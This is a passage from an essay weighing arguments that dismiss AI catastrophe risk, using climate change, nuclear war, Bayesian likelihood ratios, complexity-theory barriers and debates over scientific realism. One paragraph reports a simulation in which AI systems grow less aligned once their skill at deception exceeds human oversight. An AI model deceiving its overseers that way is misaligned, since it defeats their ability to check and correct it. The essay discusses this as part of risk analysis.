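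In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked the people worried about AI for a model. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes his remarks on the podcast EconTalk. He argued that COVID and climate change both had many models, which you could look at and test against data even if you didn't like them. He said that in about twenty years of serious discussion of AI and existential risk, there had not been "a single model done".

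In the same conversation, Cowen said that no idea should be dismissed, and he didn't say that people should ignore the risk. According to the podcast's description, which he reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. His argument is mainly about what governments may do on weak evidence.

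He was slightly wrong about the facts, because one reply to the challenge pointed to a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model is conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen for the catastrophe to occur. You estimate the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, and multiply. Small changes in the estimates make a large difference to the result. Six steps at 60% each give just under 5%, while six at 80% give about 26%. If those estimates come only from somebody's judgement, multiplying them makes the reasoning clearer but adds no data.

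Another person built a small simulation in which AI systems first became better aligned with what people want, then rapidly became less aligned once their skill at deception exceeded people's ability to oversee them. The builder sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was cool but not evidence. That seems right, because a simulation with invented inputs only shows what follows from those inputs. A third reply was that any mathematical model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", since nobody knows which path the technology will take.

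The difference Cowen points to is therefore mostly real. Climate models have past projections that anyone can check, and models of AI risk have nothing comparable. But his comparison overstates how well climate science can predict catastrophe. *The most important climate change uncertainty* observes that the economic models of climate change leave out war and mass migration because they are so hard to model. A model that excludes war cannot estimate the chance that warming leads to war, so we can learn very little from these models about the collapse of civilisation. It adds, sensibly, that this is no reason to think collapse is likely.

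If the lack of a model were enough to dismiss a worry, we could also dismiss worries about climate-driven collapse and nuclear war. Cowen doesn't seem to need a tested model before he takes a possibility seriously. According to the Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*, he and hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures have signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. That forecast, too, must rest largely on judgement and extrapolation.

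### Expert agreement

The IPCC can call human-caused warming unequivocal because the relevant scientists agree, but there is no such agreement about AI catastrophe. According to the campaigner's notes, climate scientists spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, while AI safety advocates are still working on one and might not have time to finish.

Lists of signatures are a poor measure of agreement because they show that many informed people hold a view, but not what share do. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many executives and engineers at leading AI companies signed it. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, Cowen expected more backlash than agreement and objected first to the word "extinction". The economists'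 statement is a warning about powerful AI and lost jobs, so it shouldn't count as agreement about extinction.

Probabilities are more useful than signatures, if you treat them cautiously. In 2021 Alexander cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users gave a 25% chance of a terrible global catastrophe this century and a 23% chance that AI would be involved if one happened. Together, these imply about a 6% chance of a catastrophe involving AI. The forecasters were not all experts, and the figures are old. Experts still disagreed widely in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report.

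Wide disagreement among experts about a risk is different from agreement that the risk is small. If five engineers give a bridge a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing this year and five others give it 1 in 10, the average estimate is about 5%, and the bridge should stay closed until someone finds out why they disagree. To dismiss a risk based on expert opinion, a critic would have to show that experts agree the danger is negligible, or that the worried experts have bad reasons.

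### All four differences at once

A critic might accept that no single one of these differences is enough but say that all of them together are. The best third case for testing this claim is climate change as it stood around 1965. Only the basic mechanism was well established then, though some scientists had recognised climate change as a potentially serious problem since the 1950s. Global temperatures had been flat or falling slightly since the 1940s, the models were crude, and experts had not reached agreement.

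In 1965, climate change clearly warranted funding research and planning for what to do if the warnings turned out to be right. Giving it little or no attention would have been a mistake, but a demand that the world stop burning coal at once would have been hard to justify on the evidence. The differences between AI and present-day climate change support something like this middle position on AI. The comparison isn't perfect, because people in 1965 understood carbon dioxide better than anyone now understands how an AI system would escape control.

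Some differences also count in favour of concern, so a critic who uses only those that favour dismissal has not made a fair comparison. According to the essay on climate lessons, AI will probably move faster than the climate, perhaps much faster, which leaves less time for research, and AI safety measures will probably cost a trivial amount compared with rebuilding the world's energy supply. The campaigner's notes add that a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, while billions of people emit greenhouse gases. The notes also include a difference on the other side, which is that people have claimed AI will cure cancer but never claimed this of fossil fuels.

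### Comparing claims of the same strength

Substitution can also go wrong when the AI claim is much stronger than the climate claim. Suppose someone says that human extinction from AI is too speculative to deserve attention, and a defender answers that people once called global warming speculative too. The mainstream climate claim is about grave damage rather than extinction. *Climate Change & Longtermism* gives the most likely rise in sea level on current policy as 75 centimetres this century and 10 metres over 10,000 years. That would be terrible for coastal cities but would not kill everyone.

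Many people who care about the climate would accept the matching sentence, "human extinction from climate change is too speculative to deserve attention". According to a comment on *Climate change problem profile*, essentially no serious researcher thinks climate change has a significant chance of causing extinction directly. If so, the parity objection fails against someone who dismisses only extinction, but it works much better against someone who also dismisses large disasters that leave most people alive.

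The philosopher Toby Ord estimated both risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. His figures, as EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord* lists them, were for existential catastrophe within a century, which includes the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
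| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord was one of the best-known people warning about AI, and he put its existential risk a hundred times higher than climate change's. Anyone who accepts his figures can consistently ignore existential risk from climate change and still worry about AI. But his figures are one person's judgements from before ChatGPT, and other people's differ a lot. The climate profile also gives a guess of about 1 in 1,000 for climate change's indirect contribution to extinction, but describes this as more than ten times smaller than the risk from nuclear war or pandemics, whereas Ord rated nuclear war and climate change as equal risks.

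David Thorstad, another philosopher, thinks many such estimates are far too high, and he began a series of blog posts on the subject with Ord's figure for climate change. He already says that his doubts about AI also apply to extinction from warming, so pointing this out is no objection to his view.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, also disputed what follows from high estimates of existential risk. He extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the simplest case, each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and the chance of catastrophe is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 1 in 6, this is 5*v*, the value of five centuries. If *r* is 1 in 1,000, it is 999*v*.

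Now suppose somebody removes this century's risk completely and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The expected value rises to *v*/*r*, which is 6*v* in the first case and 1,000*v* in the second. The gain is exactly *v* in both cases. A higher estimate of the risk does not make removing this century's risk more valuable, because a world that dangerous will probably not last long anyway.

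The result changes if the danger is temporary. With a risk of 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 1,000 in every later one, removing this century's risk gains about 167*v*. So pessimists also need the premise that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and Thorstad doubts the arguments for it. He is criticizing people who say that reducing these risks matters more than almost anything else. You could accept his criticism and still think that a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe deserves attention for the sake of people alive today.

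### People who reject both concerns

The parity objection is that if the reasoning used to dismiss AI risk were good, climate change would deserve little attention. Defenders of the AI concern add that climate change does deserve attention, so the reasoning is bad (*modus tollens*). Some people who reject both concerns will instead accept the reasoning and conclude, just as validly, that climate change deserves little attention (*modus ponens*).

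Gwern collects examples of this reversal in *One Man's Modus Ponens*. Someone might argue that it is wrong to eat dogs because they are intelligent and can suffer. Pigs are also intelligent and can suffer, so perhaps it is wrong to eat pigs too, or perhaps it is acceptable to eat both. Those traits don't justify treating the two animals differently, but you need evidence from outside the argument to decide which conclusion to accept.

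In the climate case, that means asking whether you have better reason to believe the IPCC's findings or the premise that connects present harm to not worrying. You have much stronger reason to believe the findings, but to show this to someone who rejects them, you have to argue about the climate. You then have two subjects in dispute instead of one, although the argument was supposed to save time.

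Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, linked concern about climate change with concern about AI risk in a series of private lectures in 2025, which news reports compressed. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), relying on recordings reviewed by the Washington Post, quotes him as saying in the opening lecture that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he used the phrase "legionnaires of the Antichrist" in the second lecture, where he also named the philosopher Nick Bostrom and complained that such people "argue for world government to stop science".

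Thiel objects to the remedy. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe, in which the Antichrist uses climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping authority. Telling Thiel that his argument would also apply to climate activists achieves nothing, because he has already applied it to them.

The American government is a less clear case than it looks. On 12 February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that President Trump called climate change "a giant scam" at the announcement, but that the agency had removed the draft's attacks on climate science. In a fact sheet, *Final Rule* (2026), the EPA instead justifies the withdrawal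 by saying that the law never let it regulate vehicle emissions for the sake of the global climate, and that its rules could not materially affect the climate anyway.

The rule does say that the agency's head "continues to harbor concerns" about the science behind the 2009 finding, as Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* quotes it, but it also says that resolving the scientific questions is unnecessary. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. The president rejects the climate concern outright, but his agency's rule rests on legal arguments and the claim that regulation would be futile, so it is a misreading to cite the repeal as a scientific finding against climate change.

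### Choosing another comparison case

If a critic rejects the climate concern, a better comparison is a danger that he already takes seriously and that shares the feature of AI risk he objects to. Nuclear war works for a critic who objects that AI catastrophe has no measured trend or tested model, but not for one who objects that the mechanism is unclear, because we know how a nuclear weapon destroys a city.

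A comparison with nuclear weapons would probably work with Thiel. In the Hoover Institution interview *Apocalypse Now*, he talked about them as something that could destroy the world. In *Part II*, he suggested that a world dictator might use fear of them to persuade people to submit. He therefore seems to accept that a danger can be real even when frightened people propose a terrible remedy for it. If that is true of nuclear weapons, the fact that some people want a world government to control AI is no evidence that AI is safe.

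A critic's own greatest fear is often a good test case too. Thiel worries about a totalitarian world state. No such state has ever existed, no tested model predicts one, and experts have reached no consensus about it. If he were to dismiss AI risk for lacking these kinds of evidence, he would have to dismiss his own worry too. A critic who is willing to give up every such worry, about nuclear war and tyranny as well as AI and the climate, is at least consistent, and only evidence about AI itself could change his mind.

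## How to tell how much a general argument proves

Some of the best arguments apply to thousands of cases at once, so it isn't a criticism of a dismissal just to say that it is general. People who complain that an argument is "too general" usually mean one of three things:

- The argument proves something false.
- The argument applies equally to real dangers and to false alarms.
- No evidence could ever answer the argument.

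Suppose someone says that a technology isn't dangerous because it has never killed anybody. This doesn't prove the technology is safe, since the same was true of the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. But most things that have never killed anybody never will, so the record is still some evidence of safety, and the speaker could defend that weaker claim.

Now suppose he says that journalists have exaggerated the danger. Journalists exaggerate both real and imaginary dangers, so this doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The post *List of Fully General Counterarguments* gives the purer example of telling an opponent that he holds his opinion only because he evolved to. Everyone evolved, including people who are right. The remark doesn't support even a weak conclusion, so claiming less doesn't help.

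The third fault is in how somebody uses an argument. A man says that if AI were really dangerous, serious people would be dealing with it. You show him serious people who are dealing with it, and he says that nobody else needs to worry, then. Each remark sounds sensible, but together they let him reach the same conclusion whatever the serious people do. A commenter on the *List of Fully General Counterarguments* described a subtler version, in which a person absorbs every objection and then counts it as support. Someone who believes that the world was created hears that living things evolved, decides that the world was created through evolution, and treats all further evidence of evolution as evidence of creation. The commenter pointed out that the new position needs two things to be true, so it is less likely to begin with than the old one.

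One counterexample is enough to refute a proof, but you have to count cases to find out whether an argument fits real dangers as often as false alarms. You can find out whether any evidence could count against the argument by asking the person making it, before either of you looks at the evidence, what would change their mind.

### Counting the cases that an argument fits

Let A be the statement "this argument can truthfully be made against the concern". For the argument about deaths, A is true whenever the thing people worry about has never killed anybody. We want to know how much learning A should change our estimate of the danger.

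Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after learning A = odds before × likelihood ratio of A

Here, "odds" means the odds that a warning is a false alarm, so the likelihood ratio is the share of false alarms that the argument fits divided by the share of real dangers that it fits.

If 10 of 100 warnings are real, the odds that any one of them is a false alarm are 9 to 1. If "journalists have exaggerated it" fits all 100, it fits 100% of the false alarms and 100% of the real warnings, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 9 to 1, and the chance that the warning is real stays at 10%, because the warnings that the argument fits are the same 100 as before, and 10 of them are still real.

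A better argument might fit 80% of the false alarms (72 of 90) and only 20% of the real dangers (2 of 10). The ratio is 4, which raises the odds of a false alarm from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1. Counting gives the same answer, because only 2 of the 74 warnings that the argument fits are real, or about 2.7%.

This second argument fails as a proof, because it would dismiss two real dangers. It is still very good evidence, and a critic who rejects it because of the two exceptions loses a reason to cut the estimate by almost three quarters. Whether 2.7% is low enough to ignore depends on how bad the danger would be. Somebody who ignored all 74 warnings would be right 72 times, but that would hardly make up for the other two if they were on the scale of a nuclear war.

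The argument doesn't fit the remaining 26 warnings, and 8 of those are real, which is about 31%. So if a danger is less likely to be real when an argument fits, it has to be more likely to be real when the argument doesn't, because the 2 real dangers in one group and the 8 in the other add up to the original 10. The man who is reassured whether or not serious people are working on AI must therefore be making a mistake, since their presence has to make danger more likely if their absence makes it less likely.

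"Most warnings are false alarms" is an odd case. It is equally true of all 100 warnings, so its likelihood ratio is 1, but it isn't worthless, because it is where the starting odds of 9 to 1 came from. You can use it once. Somebody who starts at 10% because most warnings are false, and then goes lower because most warnings are false, has counted the same fact twice. (Whether the true figure is anything like 10% depends on the records of past warnings and on which ones you count.)

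### What one comparison case is worth

In practice nobody has these counts. When a defender points out that a critic's argument also fits climate change, the two disagree about how much that matters. The answer depends on what the critic claimed.

If the critic claimed that a danger is never real when A is true, one real danger for which A is true refutes him, however the defender found it. Gaunilo could pick any island he liked because Anselm's argument was supposed to be a proof.

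If the critic claimed only that A makes a danger less likely, climate change is one observation about an unknown rate, the share of real dangers that the argument fits. Call that share *q*. We can work out roughly how much one observation should change our view of the argument. Suppose we know that the argument fits 90% of false alarms, but we have no idea what *q* is. A simple way to represent this is a uniform prior, which treats every value of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average value is then 1/2, so we should give the argument a 50% chance of fitting a randomly chosen real danger. The likelihood ratio against a concern that the argument fits is 0.9 divided by 0.5, which is 1.8.

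Suppose somebody then picks a real danger at random, and the argument fits it. This makes high values of *q* more probable than low ones. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, gives the rule for a similar problem, estimating how often the theories in a scientific field make successful predictions. You multiply the probability of each possible rate by that rate and divide by the average rate. So 0.9 becomes 1.8 times as probable as before, while 0.1 becomes only 0.2 times as probable. The average value of *q* rises from 1/2 to 2/3. (The probability density changes from 1 to 2*q*, and the integral of 2*q*² from 0 to 1 is 2/3.) The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 divided by 2/3, or 1.35.

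Each further real danger that the argument fits has a similar effect. After *n* real dangers with no misses, the average is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four, it is 5/6, and the ratio is 1.08. The last column of the table shows how this would change the probability that a warning is real if it started at 10%.

| Real dangers it fitted, with no misses | Estimated share of real dangers it fits | Likelihood ratio against a concern | Chance that the warning is real |
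|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.35 | 7.6% |
| 4 | 5/6 | 1.08 | 9.3% |
| 8 | 9/10 | 1 | 10% |

One comparison case therefore removes slightly less than half of the argument's effect on the estimate, and four remove most of it. After eight, we expect the argument to fit real dangers exactly as often as false alarms, so it no longer affects the estimate.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the critic knew nothing about *q* at the start. Suppose he had already checked 20 real dangers, picked at random, and found that his argument fitted only 2 of them. By the same method, the ratio would be 6.6, and finding that the argument also fitted climate change would lower it only to about 5.2.

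### Hand-picked cases

The calculation assumes that somebody picked the real danger at random, but defenders of the AI concern pick climate change because the argument fits it. If it hadn't fitted, they would have tried pandemics or nuclear war.

Suppose a defender goes through ten real dangers and reports one that the argument fits. If the argument fits 90% of real dangers, he is almost certain to find one, but if it fits only 20%, he still has an 89% chance. His success is therefore very weak evidence about which percentage is right. On the same uniform prior, learning that at least one of the ten fits lowers the ratio from 1.8 to only about 1.66, while learning that one randomly chosen danger fits would lower it to 1.35.

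The comparison counts for more if you list real dangers before looking at the argument, then report both those the argument would dismiss and those it wouldn't. Climate change would be on almost anyone's list, so it probably deserves more weight than a danger someone had to search for.

Critics can also hand-pick their examples. The figure of 90% came from false alarms, and a critic may more easily remember the ones that suit his argument. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) describes the same problem in the philosophy of science. You can't measure how often scientific theories succeed by looking only at the theories that mature sciences accept, because scientists chose those theories partly for their success.

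Magnus and Callender also point out that even a random sample from the past is limited. They compare it to pouring half the balls from an urn into a second urn and drawing only from the second. The draws are evidence about the first urn only if both have the same mix of balls.

Nyström discusses an objection to using past cases to judge a new one. A philosopher named Boge imagines a group of weather forecasters in ancient Greece who have had some success. He doubts that we should expect a new forecaster to do as well as the others just because she also talks about the weather. We would want to know about her methods, or whether she had any connection with the others. Nyström replies that if we know nothing else about her, we should treat her as a random pick from the group. Anyone who expects her to do worse has to say what is different about her.

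That seems right, and it applies to both sides of the argument about AI. A defender who says that AI might be unlike past false alarms has to identify the difference, and so does a critic who says that it might be unlike past dangers. That difference could make the danger more or less likely.

### General arguments that are sound

A perpetual-motion machine would do work forever without drawing on any source of energy. Inventors have proposed wheels with shifting weights, arrangements of magnets, and waterwheels that pump up the water that drives them. A physicist can reject all of these designs without studying them, because each machine would have to create energy, and energy is never created.

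We should test this argument on machines in general, because a collection of perpetual-motion machines contains no working machines that it could wrongly dismiss. "It would have to create energy" fits every perpetual-motion machine ever designed, which may make it sound like the remark about journalists, but it fits none of the machines that work. A windmill takes energy from the wind, and even a clock that nobody winds can take it from changes in air pressure. "Somebody has exaggerated how good it is", however, fits many machines that work well.

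Evidence could also have overturned the argument. A commenter on the *List of Fully General Counterarguments* said he would give up the conservation of energy if somebody produced a repeatable example of energy appearing or disappearing. Physicists thought they might have one around 1930. In one kind of radioactive decay, the emitted electrons carried less energy than the nuclei had lost. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy wasn't conserved there, while Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle was carrying off the rest. Experimenters could check Pauli's suggestion, so it wasn't just an excuse. His particle, now called the neutrino, ought to have had detectable effects, and experimenters found them in 1956.

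Computer scientists have a sound general argument that rules out a whole class of proofs. It concerns two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For instance, checking that a school timetable has no clashes is easy, but finding one that has none can be very hard. When Aaronson (2017) surveyed the question, nobody knew whether P and NP are the same class, though he thought it reasonable to conjecture that they differ and that somebody could prove it.

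In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) considered computers with an oracle, an imaginary device that determines in one step whether a given string of 0s and 1s is on a fixed list. They proved that P and NP are the same with some oracles and different with others.

To make the classes the same, you can use an oracle that solves every problem an ordinary computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, given unlimited time. A computer with this oracle can quickly solve exactly those problems, and they are also exactly the problems whose solutions it can quickly check.

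To make the classes different, Baker and colleagues used the question "does the oracle's list contain any string of this length?" A yes is easy to verify, because someone can show you the string and you can ask the oracle about it. Finding the string is hard. There are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100, so a program with time to check a million of them with the oracle will miss nearly all of them. Baker and colleagues took the fast programs one at a time and gave each a length at which it couldn't check every string. If the program answered no, they added an unchecked string of that length to the list. If it answered yes, they added nothing of that length. Every fast program therefore gives at least one wrong answer. Defeating programs one by one is a form of diagonalization, a standard method for proving that computers can't do something.

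A proof *relativizes* if every step would still be correct if computers had any oracle. A relativizing proof that P and NP are different would also show that they are different for computers with the first oracle. But P and NP are the same for those computers, so the proof must contain a mistake. The second oracle rules out any relativizing proof that P and NP are equal in the same way. No relativizing proof can therefore settle the question, and computer scientists call this the relativization barrier.

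The barrier is a parity objection in which the blank stands for a kind of computer. Gaunilo used an island to show that something was wrong with one proof, but Baker and colleagues ruled out a whole class of proofs, including those nobody had written yet. A proof could still succeed, but it would have to use a relevant difference, some fact about ordinary computers that stops being true when you add an oracle.

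People can check whether a proof falls into this class. The lecture slides *Computational Complexity* list two facts that diagonalization depends on: you can write any program as a string, and one program can simulate another efficiently. Both stay true when you add an oracle, so a proof that needs nothing else relativizes. Such proofs do establish other results, including that a computer can solve more problems when given exponentially more time. The barrier therefore shows only that diagonalization can't settle this question on its own, not that it is a bad method.

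Baker and colleagues proved that the two oracles exist, but they wrote only that they "would expect" ordinary diagonalization to carry over to computers with oracles. The relativization barrier did not stop research. Aaronson and Wigderson report in *Algebrization* that in the previous decade other researchers had proved results that got past both relativization and a second barrier, called natural proofs. They then describe a third barrier that a proof would have to overcome.

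Energy conservation and the relativization barrier each rule out anything with a certain property, and we know why nothing with that property can succeed. You can check a new machine or proof for the property without knowing whether it works. "Journalists have exaggerated it" also relies on a property, but nobody can explain why that property would make a danger unreal.

A dismissal of AI risk would be as strong as the argument against perpetual motion if it identified something that every AI catastrophe requires and no AI can have. Eugene Norman tried to do this with his remark about self-awareness, but he didn't explain why a catastrophe would require self-awareness.

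### Wholesale and retail arguments

Baker and colleagues thought their results showed that researchers were more likely to prove P and NP different by studying specific, natural problems than by using very general constructions. Magnus and Callender gave philosophers of science similar advice. They wrote about scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can see. They call an argument *wholesale* if it is about all or most of our best theories at once, and *retail* if it is about a particular kind of thing, such as neutrinos.

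The best-known wholesale argument for scientific realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. The best-known one against it is that many successful past theories turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. Magnus and Callender argue that both commit the base-rate fallacy, which means drawing a conclusion about something from evidence without considering how common it is to begin with.

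They explain the fallacy with a medical test. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. The test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If you test 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of being ill, although the likelihood ratio is 20. The test is still useful, since it is much better to quarantine 51 people than 1,000.

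A theory's success may be like a positive test result. Even if false theories rarely succeed, most successful theories could be false if true theories are rare enough among all the candidates. The argument from past failures has the same problem, because it ignores how common true theories are today. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 past theories were true and all 10 succeeded, while 6% of the false ones also succeeded. About six in seven successful theories would then be false. But if half of today's theories were true and the success rates were the same, about 94% of the successful ones would be true. The past failures might show only that true theories used to be rare.

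Magnus and Callender think this leaves the realist with a dilemma. If he has an independent way of knowing how many of our theories are true, he doesn't need the argument about miracles. Otherwise, he must assume that a good share of them are true, which his opponent denies.

Several philosophers reject the charge. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) argues that you can neglect a base rate only if you have access to it, and nobody has access to this one. That may be a fair point about the word "neglect", but the conclusion still doesn't follow. If you have no idea how rare a disease is, you can't conclude from a positive test that you probably have it.

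Others deny that the argument is about probabilities. Fitzpatrick, in *Doing Away with the No Miracles Argument*, prefers to defend realism case by case, but he agrees with the philosopher Stathis Psillos that the charge depends on forcing the argument into an unsuitable probabilistic form. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, replies that the argument is naturally probabilistic. Dyck, in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, also finds Psillos's defence inadequate. A realist who says that our theories are probably true seems to need probabilities to explain what that means.

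The most promising reply, which Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed and Nyström defends, supplies the missing base rate. Suppose scientists have tested 100 theories in some field, 60 of them made successful predictions, and false theories succeed at most 10% of the time. False theories can then account for at most 10 of the successes, so at least 50 of the theories must be true. This is valid, but somebody has to count the theories. Magnus and Callender think it is impossible even to sample them fairly, whereas Nyström thinks a rough range might be enough. The reply also assumes that false theories rarely succeed, which many opponents of realism dispute.

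Retail arguments mostly avoid the problem. According to Magnus and Callender, scientists argued for atoms from experiments, such as Jean Perrin's work on the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, and these persuaded people who had been firmly opposed. Nobody argued for atoms on the grounds that most theories about atoms turn out to be true. When physicists do need a base rate, they can often get it independently. To be confident they had discovered the W particle, they had to know how often other processes produce events that look the same, and they could work this out from well-tested theories of those processes. Magnus and Callender concede that the distinction is one of degree, because we can know some base rates better than others.

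"Most predicted catastrophes never came" is a wholesale argument about warnings, while "Current AI systems can't do this particular thing" is a retail argument that somebody can test. The wholesale argument still matters because it provides the starting odds, but two people could argue about those odds without learning anything about AI.

Some wholesale arguments don't rely on base rates. One is that the evidence for a theory always fits some rival theory equally well, so we should never believe in things that we can't see. Magnus and Callender think it is hard to give this argument the right strength. If it is too strong, it also undermines ordinary predictions about things we can see, but whether a weaker version works depends on the details of each case, so it is no longer wholesale. The principle that nobody needs to worry about anything unprecedented has the same problem. Its strong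 form also dismisses the risk of nuclear war between superpowers, and anyone who uses a weaker form has to explain why AI isn't an exception.

Retail evidence has limits too. Fitzpatrick discusses an objection from Psillos, who points out that Perrin's experiments never convinced the physicist Pierre Duhem. Duhem thought that explaining what we see by things we can't see was dubious metaphysics, so no experiment of that kind could have changed his mind. Tests of AI systems will likewise fail to persuade someone who holds that only past catastrophes are evidence of future ones. You have to discuss that principle with them first, and a single comparison case can be very useful because they claim the principle has no exceptions.

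## Testing "people have predicted disaster before and been wrong"

Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI company according to Freethink's *Daniel Jeffries*, wrote a thread comparing the backlash against AI with the backlash against coffee. Kings and queens shut down coffee houses because they thought they bred revolution, and powerful men in parts of the Islamic world attacked coffee on moral grounds. Coffee is now an ordinary drink, and Jeffries expected AI to become just as accepted. He predicted that people would think less about the end times as they used AI, and that within ten years children would wonder what the fuss had been about. The thread got more than 800,000 views, and *AI #45*, a newsletter, quotes it along with many mocking replies.

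algon33, in *the doomers were right*, a 2025 essay, attributes the coffee comparison to the AI researcher Yann LeCun as well. LeCun has certainly used similar examples. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that people always fear new technology. Electricity was going to kill everyone, and trains would be horrible because nobody could breathe above 50 kilometres an hour. He recommended the Pessimist Archive, a website of old newspaper clippings in which people blame jazz or comic books for the troubles of the day.

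History wasn't LeCun's whole case, though. He also asked which dangers are real and which are imagined, and he gave reasons that were specifically about AI. He expected progress to be gradual, and he thought engineers would make AI safe by improving the design step by step, as they did with jet engines. The argument to test here is the one that uses only the history:

- People have predicted disasters before, and they were wrong.
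- Some people now predict a disaster from AI.
- Therefore, nobody need worry about a disaster from AI.

### The climate version

People already make this argument about climate change. In September 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes most climate regulation, released a collection of failed environmental predictions from the previous fifty years. According to the Washington Examiner's *Goose eggs* (2019), it contained 30 predictions by experts, government scientists and public figures such as Al Gore and Prince Charles. The institute claimed that none of the apocalyptic ones had come true by their predicted dates.

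The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century* cites two failed predictions about Arctic ice. Al Gore predicted in 2009 that the North Pole would be completely free of ice in five years, and a US Navy scientist concluded in 2013 that the summer ice would all be gone by 2016.

The premises of the climate version are therefore true, but it is false that nobody need worry about climate change, so the argument is not a proof. It could still be decent evidence if past warnings show that new ones are probably false, and most of the dispute is about whether they do.

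### Alexander's attempts to repair it

In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to work out what people could mean when they bring up coffee. He compared their argument with the argument that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly thought that halibut weren't fish. Nobody would accept the fish argument, and he wanted to know why the coffee argument sounds any better.

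People who make this argument may have a general rule in mind. "Most technologies don't go wrong" wouldn't cover overpopulation and global cooling, which people also cite but which aren't technologies. "The world never ends" wouldn't cover them either, because those warnings were about many people dying rather than everyone. Alexander thought that plenty of prophecies of mass death had come true, and gave the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as examples. One of his readers imagined a sceptic replying that nobody had predicted those far enough ahead to count.

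Alexander then remembered that he had once liked a very similar argument. Stuart Russell, a researcher who warned about superintelligence, had pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had found this a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But a hostile reader could restate it as "at least one thing was possible, therefore superintelligent AI is possible", which is no better than the halibut argument.

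He looked for an interpretation that would make either argument a good one. The example might be an existence proof, which shows only that people can be wrong about this kind of thing. That refutes someone who is 100% certain, but hardly anybody is. For example, if you are sure you won't win the lottery, hearing about somebody who did won't change your mind.

The Rutherford example is slightly better than the coffee example because Russell used it to support a weaker claim. Some people do think that superintelligence must be impossible if leading experts say so, and Rutherford is a counterexample to that principle. The coffee example only refutes the idea that everything people fear turns out to be terrible, which nobody believes. But using Rutherford to argue that superintelligence is likely would be as bad as the coffee argument, because, as Alexander noted, people also said perpetual motion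 was impossible, and they were right.

Maybe one example is supposed to remind the listener of many others. Coffee might bring to mind the panics over marijuana and violent video games. But a different example would bring to mind tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which people didn't worry about enough. To use the reminder properly, you would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thought that nobody had shown this and that it might be impossible in principle. He also admitted that requiring such proof would rule out more than 90% of ordinary discussion.

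Finally, the example might be one small piece of evidence among many. Suppose somebody says that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If he went looking for Russian advantages, he has shown only that Russia is ahead in at least one of perhaps a hundred respects, which you could have guessed. The tanks would be slight evidence that Russia will win if he came across them by chance. Similarly, the coffee example would be slight evidence only if Jeffries had been surveying past worries without caring how they turned out. Even then, Alexander thought one more case would hardly matter, given how much we already know about which things are dangerous.

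He concluded that he still didn't understand what these people were thinking. He is right that one example proves next to nothing, but he gives up on the reminder too quickly. People have a rough sense of how often alarms turn out to be false, which is better than having no sense of it at all.

### Which past warnings to count

The best defence of the argument is that false alarms greatly outnumber real ones, so people should start out sceptical of any new warning. This is sensible, but easy to take too far. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, wrote that what people predict usually doesn't happen, and that usually nobody predicted the big things that do. By this logic, the commenter wrote, predictions of AI doom should make doom seem *less* likely.

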